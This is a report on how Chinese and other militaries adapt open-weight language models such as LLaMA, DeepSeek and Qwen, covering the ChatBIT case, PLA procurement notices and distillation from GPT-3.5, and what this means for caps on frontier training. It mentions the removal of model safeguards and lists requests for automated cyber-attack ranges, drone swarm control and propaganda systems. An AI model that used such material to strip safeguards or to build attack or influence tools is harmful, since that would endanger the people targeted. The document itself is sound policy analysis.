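# Military and intelligence use of open-weight language models, and whether it could replace frontier training

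## What are open-weight models, and why do armed forces want them?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Armed forces and intelligence services in China, the United States and allied states download open-weight language models, adapt them with their own data and run them on closed networks. Most of the public evidence comes from procurement notices, research papers, vendor tests and official statements. A notice requesting a system does not prove that anyone uses one.

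Military use of open-weight models also matters for arms control. Under some proposed international agreements on AI, states would stop or cap the training of new frontier models. Defence ministries have reason to resist such limits if they believe their security depends on that training. They have less reason to do so if open-weight models can already meet their needs.

### Weights and who holds them

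A large language model generates text by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. It computes each prediction through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it multiplies its input by at each step. They start out random. Training software compares the model's prediction with the actual next token in a text, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls this first stage pretraining and distinguishes it from a second, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

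Once a model has been trained, anyone with its weights and suitable chips and software can run it without the training data or the original computers.

*Two Loops*, a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China, defines closed models as proprietary models that users can reach only through the developer's own interface or an approved software connection (Luong, 2026). The user's text normally goes to servers the developer controls, so the developer can log or refuse requests, replace the model with a new version, or close the user's account. The developer can do none of this when users run downloaded weights on their own machines.

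Luong notes that most models described as open come without the training data and code that a fully open-source release would include. The research group Epoch AI divides open-weight models into those licensed for unrestricted use and those with restrictions. But nothing in a downloaded file enforces its licence, so the term "open-weight" covers every model with public weights, whatever its licence terms.

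Downloading a model is much easier than running it. The strongest open-weight model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Its 2.8 trillion parameters fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or about 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). The compressed version needs at least 18 data-centre chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the weights. Google's Gemma 4 31B, with 31 billion parameters, needs one. The larger model can therefore be housed in a headquarters but not in a vehicle.

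### Adapting a model

Adaptation is any change that fits an existing model, the base model, to a user's work. (Luong uses "base model" more narrowly, for the pretrained version before any further training.)

Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, specialised set of data. A team might collect several thousand questions like those an intelligence analyst asks, each with the answer an expert would give, and run the same cycle of predicting, comparing and adjusting. This produces a new set of weights, or a small file of corrections to the old ones. Fine-tuning works well for teaching a model vocabulary, report formats and ways of responding. It is a poor way to store facts that change, because a fact learned this way has no source attached and, once outdated, stays that way until someone trains the model again.

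Retrieval gives a model new information without changing its weights. Software splits the user's documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts each question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model then uses those passages to answer. Intelligence staff can add a report and have it inform answers minutes later, and a reader can check the passage. If the search misses the right passage, though, the model answers without it.

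A third method is to build tools around the model. Software gives the model a list of permitted actions, such as searching a database or running a program. The model writes a request in a fixed format, the software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model writes its next request. A model that works through many such steps towards a goal is called an agent. Small differences in model quality matter more for agents than for answering single questions. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and no mistake can be repaired, a 50-step task succeeds about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 22 per cent if each step succeeds 97 per cent of the time.

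Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. According to Luong, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used it to pass the reasoning behaviour of its R1 model to smaller models of 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, which cost less to run. For an army, distillation is one way to get a model that fits in a vehicle instead of one that fills a server room. Because it needs only the stronger model's outputs, a developer can also distil a closed model to which it has paid access. To the extent that open models improve through distillation, a halt to frontier training would slow them too, because there would be no new, stronger models to distil.

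### Training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, and frontier training is the training of a new model intended to match or exceed the most capable existing ones. Regulators usually measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The standard estimate is

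C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again, which is four.

In an example from the European Union's guidelines on AI models, reproduced in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, which fits the formula. Another example in the guidelines uses hardware time instead. About 370,000 hours of work by Nvidia H100 chips came to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 5 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip.

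Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a fraction of the parameters is active for any one token, and N should count only those. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters but activates 32 billion per token. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which by the formula implies about 30 trillion training tokens. Using the full trillion for N would overstate the compute about thirtyfold.

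The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch estimates that it took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but marks the estimate as speculative. More recent frontier runs may well be smaller. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN pointed out that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there noted that Anthropic's very strongest models could still have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

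At the H100 rate above, 10,000 chips would take about eight months to perform 10^26 FLOP. Fine-tuning takes far less compute. Training a 31-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of military text takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or about eleven hours on one chip. A treaty limit could therefore be set far above what an army uses to adapt a model and still bind every frontier developer.

Training compute is a loose guide to what a model can do. Kimi K2.5 used less than an eightieth of the compute that Grok 4 did, but scores 148 on Epoch's index of general capability to Grok 4's 147, a difference well within the margin of error. Kimi came out six months later. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives several reasons why the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened. Developers find more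 efficient methods, models use more compute while answering, and training data increasingly comes from other models.

### Why run a model locally?

The military case for open weights predates the current models. In 2024, *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, set out much of that case for the Pentagon. The paper described its evidence as preliminary and left the costs for others to calculate.

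The first reason armed forces want open-weight models is secrecy. They keep their most sensitive data on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet or to any less secure network, so users on these networks cannot reach a model on a company's public servers. They can, however, copy downloaded weights from a disk and run the model on the same network as the data. CSIS counts this ability to run models on the Pentagon's own infrastructure as a key advantage. The advantage is not decisive, because a company can agree to install its closed model inside a government's secure data centre. In that case, the government must vet the model's developer as well as the firm that builds the application, which CSIS expects to slow an already difficult purchasing process.

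Armed forces also want models that can run without a remote server, because an enemy can jam radio links, cut cables and attack satellites. This argument rests on the nature of war more than on any documented failure of a military language model. The need to run models locally also favours small ones. CSIS mentions the need for low power use and for systems embedded in equipment, and a ship or forward command post can carry only a fraction of the hardware that Kimi K3.1 Pro requires. The performance of the best open model is therefore a poor guide to the abilities of much of what would run at the front.

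Open weights also make an army less dependent on its supplier. A company can suspend a customer, change its terms, go bankrupt or come under pressure from its own government, but none of that affects a copy the customer already holds. Britain's AI Security Institute warns in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that nobody can recall a model after release and that users can remove its safeguards. An army that wants a dependable supply sees both as benefits. However, it can only count on keeping the version it has. It will get a newer one only if a developer chooses to publish it, and many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), Beijing's support has played a substantial part in their success and is not guaranteed to continue.

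The last reason is control over behaviour. The owner of the weights can train a model to follow a service's doctrine or to stop refusing questions about weapons, and can also keep it from changing. CSIS notes that the performance of closed models has drifted over time, which is awkward for a force that has tested and approved one version. And because any competent contractor can work on open weights, the original vendor has no monopoly on maintenance. CSIS compares this with the US Army's purchase of a new assault aircraft, when the Army rejected a bid $3.6 billion lower than the winner's in favour of a company that gave full access to the technical data needed for repairs.

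### How far behind are open models?

These advantages would matter little if open models were much worse than closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Raschka used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. Kimi scored 337, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368 by December. The first public closed model to match Kimi's score, Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. This lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. The lag measures time, so it does not show how much worse the open model is at any particular job.

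Other measures of how open-weight models compare with the frontier give different results. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, recorded that when Kimi first became available in October, Artificial Analysis scored it above Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, on a different scale. But 问舟 reported that it came thirteenth among all models on a ranking drawn from more than 17,500 real sessions of agent work. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months over the first part of 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates a longer lag of six to seven months for offensive and defensive cyber work.

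*How far behind are open models?*, an undated LessWrong analysis of 17 tests, may be the most informative comparison for military purposes. It found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. This is probably because developers tune their models, knowingly or not, to questions they can see. Classified work resembles the secret tests because its material has never been on the internet, so a defence ministry would be prudent to assume a longer lag than the headline figure of three months.

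These figures all exclude models that companies have built but not released. According to 机器之心, Anthropic alone had three in early December 2026, dating from August, September and November, and the November model scored well above Fable 5.2 on the company's internal measure. A government with early access to such a model would have a longer lead over users of open-weight models than any public index shows.

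The value of that lead depends on the task. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread through repetitive automation, while closed developers may pull ahead where they can train on feedback from their own users. Sorting and translating documents seems closer to repetitive automation. For some tasks, a model may reach sufficiency, the point at which a better one would add little military value. Other tasks may depend on relative advantage, the value of having a better model than a rival's, in which case no fixed level of capability is enough.

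An international agreement to stop or cap frontier training (a "restraint agreement") could let states keep the models they already have. Armies could go on running and adapting the weights they have stored. States could also keep the chips, staff, data and know-how to resume training if a rival cheated (their "latent capacity"). If public models already serve most military needs, what would a state give up by ending frontier training?

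## What did Chinese military researchers do with Llama in 2024?

ChatBIT, a question-answering model for intelligence work, is the best-known early case of military researchers adapting an open-weight model. A Chinese team built it from Llama, the American company Meta's family of models. Most people outside China learned of it on 1 November 2024 from a Reuters report by Pomfret and Pang, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. Within hours, members of the US Congress were calling for tighter export controls. Two errors have circulated since, about which Llama model the team used and how well ChatBIT performed. The original Chinese paper, from June 2024, clears up most of the confusion.

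### What the team built

In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that could answer questions about open-source intelligence, which analysts draw from public material such as news reports and published research. They wrote that existing language models produced too many made-up facts for this work. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects from the internet and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters.

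Cheung (2024) reports in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* that the team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to its layers. Cheung follows Chinese military technology for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank.

Two of the six authors worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. Geng Guotong was at its Military Science Information Research Center and Li Weiwei at its National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology. Three others, including the lead author, were at the Beijing Institute of Technology, which has long-standing ties to China's arms industry and probably gave ChatBIT its name. The sixth was at Minzu University. Reuters counted three institutions, presumably counting the academy's two institutes as one. The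 paper lists only one source of funding, a grant from Beijing's municipal science foundation. ChatBIT looks more like a university project with military co-authors than the product of a PLA laboratory, although the paper appeared in a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology.

The researchers intended the model for intelligence analysis first, and said they would later explore using it for strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making. Pomfret and Pang found nothing in the paper to indicate whether anyone had put the model into service, and neither China's defence ministry nor the institutions answered their questions.

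Zhang and colleagues tested ChatBIT against Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot. LMSYS, an academic group, had made Vicuna by fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 user conversations with ChatGPT, according to its announcement, *Vicuna* (2023). ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. Both measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much an answer's words and short phrases overlap with those in a reference answer.

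The team concluded that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information, but word overlap is weak evidence of accuracy. An answer that gets a missile's range wrong but otherwise matches the reference would still score almost as well as a correct one. ChatBIT had also trained on military questions and answers, while Vicuna had trained on general chat, so part of ChatBIT's lead may come from learning the expected phrasing. Cheung describes two examples from the paper that are better evidence about content. ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory, while Vicuna got it wrong. ChatBIT also explained a Chinese method for rating weapons in depth, while Vicuna's answer was superficial. The developers picked both examples, so they show that ChatBIT could do better but not how often it did.

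### The other papers

The Reuters report described several projects, including ChatBIT. In another, researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to help train software that jams enemy radar in air combat. According to Cheung, the language model chose the general jamming settings, while a smaller program, trained by trial and error, reacted to the opponent's manoeuvres from moment to moment. In one simulation, this raised the program's score by about 25 to 31 per cent. The researchers calculated the score with their own reward formula, so the increase does not show how much better the software would perform against a real radar.

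Another paper, from June 2024, described using Llama to process large amounts of data for the police. Cheung also describes work that Reuters did not mention. Researchers at a science institute of the arms manufacturer NORINCO explored using models such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises.

### Which Llama was it?

Reuters described the model the researchers used in two ways. Early copies of its report, such as the one in Pakistan Today, said they used "an earlier Llama 13B". Reuters later changed this to "Llama 2 13B". A copy in The Japan Times seems to have been made partway through this edit, because the sentence breaks off after "that Meta". The final wording wrongly dates the release of Llama 2 13B to February 2023, when Meta introduced the first LLaMA. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) gives the Llama 2 release date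 as 18 July 2023.

Cheung makes the same mistake. He calls the base model Llama 2, but the training set of one trillion tokens he describes and the February 2023 paper he cites both belong to the first LLaMA. That paper, *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), lists one trillion tokens for its 13-billion-parameter model. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) still misidentifies the base as Llama-2-13b.

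Zhang and colleagues write "LLaMA-13B", Meta's name for the first model, in both the Chinese and English abstracts. So their base was almost certainly the first LLaMA, which was 16 months old when the paper appeared. The AVIC and NORINCO teams did use Llama 2, which may be how the two models became confused.

### Where the 90 per cent came from

Reuters reported that ChatBIT had outperformed some other models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's GPT-4. Some outlets shortened this to say that ChatBIT itself reached 90 per cent of GPT-4's performance, which nobody had measured.

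The figure is for Vicuna. In March 2023, LMSYS put 80 questions to Vicuna and several other chatbots and had GPT-4, which was not itself tested, mark the answers out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 in total, 92 per cent of ChatGPT's 693. LMSYS called the exercise "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at marking mathematics and programming.

GPT-4 was the judge that compared Vicuna with ChatGPT, but later accounts treat it as the model Vicuna was compared with. Cheung writes that Vicuna allegedly achieved about 90 per cent of GPT-4's performance, and the Reuters sentence probably reflects the same confusion. ChatBIT beat Vicuna on word overlap in military answers, while Vicuna came close to ChatGPT when GPT-4 judged their answers to general questions. Because the two tests measured different things, their results cannot be combined to score ChatBIT against ChatGPT, even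 with the confusion corrected.

### What the adaptation cost

We can roughly estimate the computing involved with the formula from the previous section, C = 6 × N × D. Zhang and colleagues give the number of records but not their length, so we assume that each record has 500 tokens and that the team trained on the whole set three times. D is then 100,000 × 500 × 3, or 150 million tokens.

Fine-tuning: 6 × (13 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

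Original training: 6 × (13 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) ≈ 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP

On these assumptions, adapting the model took about 1/6,700 of the computing Meta used to train it. At the rate used earlier, a single H100 chip would need six and a half hours for the fine-tuning and about five years for the original training. LoRA reduces the computing needed for fine-tuning by about a third, because the software doesn't have to calculate adjustments for the frozen weights.

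The conclusion would hold even if the assumptions were well off. Each record would have to be about 33,000 tokens long, the length of a short book, for fine-tuning to take even 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training.

Vicuna offers a practical check on the ChatBIT estimate, since it started from the same base model and used a data set of similar size. LMSYS trained it in one day on eight A100 chips, an older Nvidia model. That is at most 192 chip-hours, about one 700th of the 135,000 that LMSYS lists for LLaMA-13B itself. This share is about ten times the one estimated for ChatBIT, probably because Vicuna's conversations were longer and a small cluster uses its chips less efficiently. The training cost about $300. These figures exclude the staff time spent collecting and cleaning the data, which may well have been the larger expense.

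If a restraint agreement capped training runs at 10^26 FLOP, for example, ChatBIT's fine-tuning would use less than one eight-millionth of the limit. Even training LLaMA-13B would use less than a thousandth of it, so a state could lawfully train a model of that size from scratch.

### Why the licence did not stop it

Meta had forbidden this use from the start. The *LLaMA License Agreement*, which governed the first model, allowed only non-commercial research and ruled out "military purposes" and surveillance. When Reuters asked about ChatBIT, Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, called any use by the PLA "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The ban that Reuters quoted, on "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", comes from the terms for later versions of Llama, but ChatBIT breached the first licence just as clearly.

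Under that licence, a user who breaks the terms automatically loses the right to use the model but still has the file. Meta could sue, but only in the courts of San Mateo County, California, which have no practical power over a PLA institute. Meta would also have to find out about the breach first, and Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* points out that this is hard when the model runs on someone else's hardware. ChatBIT came to light because its makers published a paper about it. If they had kept it on an air-gapped network and published nothing, Meta would probably never have known.

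Meta also could not control who had the weights. *Hidden Holes* (2024), a study of the structure of language models, notes that they had leaked early on. Users could therefore get them without applying to Meta. The licence treats use of the software as acceptance of its terms, but this helps only in court, and Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers".

Nover wrote in *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* that Meta had taken unspecified action against the developers. Pomfret and Pang report only that Meta said it took measures to prevent misuse, and it is hard to see what action could have worked. Within days of their report, Meta opened Llama to US national security agencies and their contractors. It kept the general ban on military use, which was still in its terms for Llama 4 in 2025.

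### How much does ChatBIT prove?

In a statement that Fortune (2024) printed, Meta also argued that the alleged role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant because Chinese companies were releasing open models as fast as American companies or faster.

A set of 100,000 records, the size used for ChatBIT, is ordinary for fine-tuning. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, dismissed it as "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens in most training sets, but those trillions are used to train a base model, and ChatBIT started from one that was already trained. Vicuna's makers used fewer records than the Chinese team and still improved LLaMA a great deal. When GPT-4 marked the two models' answers, Vicuna scored 694 and LLaMA 513.

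Other evidence better supports Pineau's doubt about what the researchers had achieved. They wanted to stop a model from inventing facts, but fine-tuning is a poor tool for that. LMSYS warned that Vicuna, which was made in much the same way, might still get facts wrong and was not good at reasoning.

The model's age is a stronger objection. In *What is and isn’t concerning about China’s AI surprise*, an opinion article in The Hill, Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center wrote that LLaMA-13B was 155th on a public ranking of chatbots, and compared the worry about it to fear that China's army might find a use for Windows XP. The model was weak even when new. Touvron and colleagues found that it solved 18 per cent of a set of middle-school mathematics problems. It was also an odd choice for work in Chinese, because two-thirds of its training data was English web text and the 20 languages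 in its Wikipedia portion all use the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet. The team may have taken what was available when it began.

Mittelsteadt also suggests that the PLA research could be fabricated or released for political effect. There is little reason to suspect this of the ChatBIT paper, which claims a lead of only two or three points over a chatbot that cost $300 to train. Any competent university group could have achieved that.

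No public evidence shows that the PLA ever used ChatBIT. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wrote that the PLA had "deployed" a Llama-derived model months before American forces were allowed to use one, but neither the ChatBIT paper's abstract nor the Reuters report shows deployment. A second paper in the same issue of the journal suggests the work was at an earlier stage. Wu, Guo and Hou (2024), who all worked at the same information centre as Geng and study publicly available audio and video, judged that models able to handle images and sound were still some way from direct use in their field.

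Cheung told Reuters that the case was the first substantial evidence of PLA experts systematically researching open models and trying to use them for military purposes. "Substantial" seems fair, since the academy's researchers put their names to the work and teams at AVIC and NORINCO were trying similar things with Llama 2. "Systematically" is a stronger claim than the papers support, because they contain no evidence of a common programme and researchers everywhere were experimenting with Llama at the time. Later work has strengthened his case, however. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) judged it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry had built intelligence tools with both open and proprietary models, some of them foreign.

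ChatBIT is good evidence that Chinese military researchers were interested in Llama, but weak evidence that the military benefited from it. To get started, the team needed only a downloaded model, text from the internet and perhaps a few hundred dollars' worth of computing.

In Washington, the debate soon shifted to future releases. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited the case in support of the ENFORCE Act, a bill to allow export controls on AI models. The Foundation for American Innovation, which favoured such controls, agreed that Chinese access to LLaMA-13B mattered little, but worried about the much stronger models that Meta had promised to publish. But American export controls and licences don't cover Chinese models. The foundation itself noted that one, from DeepSeek, already rivalled a recent 70-billion-parameter Llama on most tests, and the PLA later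 turned to Chinese models.

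## How does the Chinese military use open models now?

By 2026, Chinese military buyers were asking suppliers for Chinese models by name. DeepSeek appears most often in the published examples, which also include Alibaba's Qwen, Zhipu's GLM, Moonshot's Kimi and models from MiniMax. Chinese military researchers also distil smaller models from closed American ones.

### From Llama to DeepSeek

The earliest known request dates from October 2024, shortly before the news about ChatBIT. A military buyer wanted GLM models on an office network, where staff could adapt them for local use. Two committees of the US House of Representatives revealed the notice through an investigation. The Indian news agency IANS gives the fullest press account of their purchasing evidence in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

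DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, and at least one PLA unit was requesting the company's models by March. Over about six months that year, military buyers issued dozens of documents calling for tools built on DeepSeek, according to the Jamestown Foundation's October report, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. PLA researchers explained the choice by saying that DeepSeek had reduced the computing power needed for advanced reasoning, so that it could run on Huawei's chips. The military would then not need an American company for either the model or the hardware.

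In May 2026 a buyer asked for four model families (DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax) to run on an internal military network with no internet access. The project's staff would use them to write software and build agents. Asking for four families suggests that the buyer wanted to compare them or switch between them, and did not want to depend on a single developer.

At least one PLA research laboratory was probably still seeking a descendant of an American model, Meta's Llama, in May 2025, though. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a request from that month in which the laboratory wanted to use "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B to help model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, probably meaning how objects look to radar and heat sensors. "DeepSeek-70B" is almost certainly the model DeepSeek made by distilling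 R1 into Llama 3.3.

The same laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which American export controls bar from China. The two models together need about 200 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, and sixteen H100s have 1,280. That leaves plenty of memory for fine-tuning, simulations or many users at once. Sixteen chips are far too few for frontier training, because at the rate used earlier they would take about 400 years to perform 10^26 FLOP.

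### Where the records come from

McFaul and Bresnick work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. With a colleague, they had already published the largest study of PLA purchasing, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026). It drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to pick these out of a larger collection, then had a language model translate them. They read many of the requests themselves, and went back to the Chinese text for those they analysed.

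The 9,000 requests range from sonar software to face recognition at base gates, so the total doesn't show how many language models the PLA has tried to buy. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by task because many were vague or covered several tasks. The study period also ends just before DeepSeek released R1. The study is therefore better evidence of what the PLA wanted from AI in general than of its turn to DeepSeek.

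McFaul and Bresnick's April 2026 article covers three years of notices and names particular models. They wrote it ahead of a congressional debate on export controls, argued for tighter controls, and promised a fuller study later. Outsiders cannot easily check either work. The notices are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues withheld references to individual documents because of their sensitivity.

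The Jamestown Foundation searched a PLA procurement platform that carries around 25,000 new notices a day, or about 4.5 million over six months. Even a hundred DeepSeek notices would make up only one in 45,000 of these, although most of the rest presumably concern things like food, fuel and building work.

The House committees were mainly interested in American companies that use Chinese models. In the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release of 20 November, the two Republican chairmen presented the inquiry as a warning about dependence on China. They want to restrict Chinese models in the United States, and the military notices support their case. That is a reason to be careful with the committees' interpretation, but there is little reason to doubt that the notices exist, since CSET and Jamestown independently found similar ones.

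McFaul and Bresnick report that in March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province issued a notice asking for a cyber range, a closed network on which staff can practise attack and defence. The range had to work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". This may be the same cyber range notice that the committees cite, since they quote the same two phrases, but IANS dates that one to 10 July, without giving a year.

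The two accounts probably describe the same project, because they share wording. Military buyers can publish a project at more than one stage (the May 2026 document was only a request for comments), so the July notice could be a later round of the March one. But units also seem to copy each other's text. Probasco and colleagues found requests for base security systems whose requirements were "strikingly similar to one another". The public accounts don't show which explanation is right, so it is safer to count one cyber range than two.

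### What buyers want the models to do

The requests that name a model cover a wide range of work.

| Use | What the buyer wanted | Models named | Date of notice | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Models on an office network, open to local adaptation | GLM | October 2024 | IANS |
| Cyber training | A cyber range with automated attack functions | DeepSeek and others | March 2025, or 10 July | McFaul and Bresnick; IANS |
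| Sensor research | Electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek, Qwen | May 2025 | McFaul and Bresnick |
| Translation and documents | Translating, extracting facts, answering questions and drafting, plus flight path and image analysis | DeepSeek | August 2025 | McFaul and Bresnick |
| Command | Servers for developing an "intelligent command information system" | DeepSeek, Qwen | January 2026 | IANS |
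| Software and agents | Models on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | May 2026 | IANS |
| Medicine | Writing and checking medical records, helping with clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen | 2 July | IANS |
| Drone coordination | A control system for groups of unmanned vehicles | DeepSeek | Not given | McFaul and Bresnick |
| Propaganda | A model for use with "psychological attack" systems | DeepSeek | Not given | McFaul and Bresnick |

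Translation and document work has the longest history. In 2023 and 2024, PLA buyers were asking for software to translate Ukrainian and English texts, turn foreign broadcasts into searchable text as they aired, and write weekly and monthly reports on what it found. A general language model can do much of this with little adaptation, which may be why a single request in August 2025 could combine so many of these jobs. Processing medical records is similar work.

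The requests for propaganda tools also follow earlier ones, made before DeepSeek became popular. One buyer asked for a system that would use a language model to collect material from across the internet and analyse people as targets for influence. Another wanted a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes. Language models help by writing persuasive text in many languages and sorting large numbers of social media posts.

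It is harder to tell what the drone and command requests would involve. A language model is too slow to steer each aircraft in a swarm. It could plausibly turn an officer's instruction into tasks for other software to assign, but the published description does not cover this. PLA buyers were seeking drone control systems anyway, including one for more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The requests that CSET describes from that period mention other kinds of AI. The January 2026 notice was for servers on which developers could work with Qwen and DeepSeek. It is evidence that someone planned to build a command system with those models, but nobody has shown that the system exists.

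### What a notice proves

A procurement notice shows that a military unit wanted something enough to describe it publicly and invite bids, but not that a company delivered the system, that it worked, or that anyone uses it. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own data. Most of the requests they read had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and they concluded that many were for trials or prototypes. They found no requests for major weapons systems.

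The sample is skewed in other ways. The PLA publishes notices partly to attract commercial firms that have never worked for it, so the notices probably over-represent off-the-shelf software and cheap experiments. They also omit classified purchases. Actual military use could be smaller than the notices suggest, because trials fail, or larger, because the most serious projects are secret and units can download and try an open model without buying anything.

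Contract awards are somewhat better evidence, because a buyer has agreed to pay. The Jamestown Foundation reports that private companies won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek tools for the PLA. A prominent one, Shanxi 100 Trust, sells servers based mainly on Huawei processors and appears to earn much of its revenue from defence contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi (several million US dollars). This shows demand for hardware that can run models locally, but not what the buyers run on it.

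Patents are weaker evidence than either, because an inventor can apply for a patent on a system that nobody has built, and may do so to impress an employer. Haver's study for Recorded Future relied partly on patents.

The clearest public statement of actual use comes from a senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang aircraft design institute who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters. In May 2025 he said his team was using DeepSeek, and praised its potential for aeronautical research. He was describing design work in industry rather than use in combat, and he did not say how much difference the model had made.

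Sceptical PLA writers cited by Jamestown complained of delays that varied between runs, results they could not reproduce when the network was under stress, and tests too small to support firm conclusions. They also reported risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Writers at the army's artillery and air defence academy considered R1 too big for small unmanned vehicles and preferred the "more compact" V3, despite its weaker reasoning. This comparison is strange because DeepSeek made R1 from V3 and both have 671 billion parameters. Perhaps the writers were thinking of one of the small distilled models.

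The enthusiasts' numbers are no more reliable. A paper from the National University of Defense Technology says DeepSeek used about 40 per cent less energy in training than GPT-4-class systems, and another says it is an eighth of GPT-4's size, small enough for drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or energy use. At one byte per parameter, the full DeepSeek model would need at least nine 80-gigabyte data-centre chips to hold its weights, so any version that runs on a drone must be far smaller and weaker.

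McFaul and Bresnick write that public notices do not allow comprehensive claims about PLA adoption of commercial models. That fits their evidence better than their statement in the same article that their findings show the PLA "is deploying" these models. The House committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

### Learning from American models

An army cannot run a closed American model on its own network, but it can copy some of the model's abilities. The main evidence of such copying is a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, reprinted by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who had earlier written about ChatBIT, analysed more than 60 of the papers. Reuters checked them and added about two dozen military-linked cases.

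The clearest example comes from PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing, whose researchers wanted software that could summarise computer code to help programmers find their way around large programs. They considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise a set of code and trained a domestic model to produce similar summaries from the same code. The domestic model could run entirely inside military networks.

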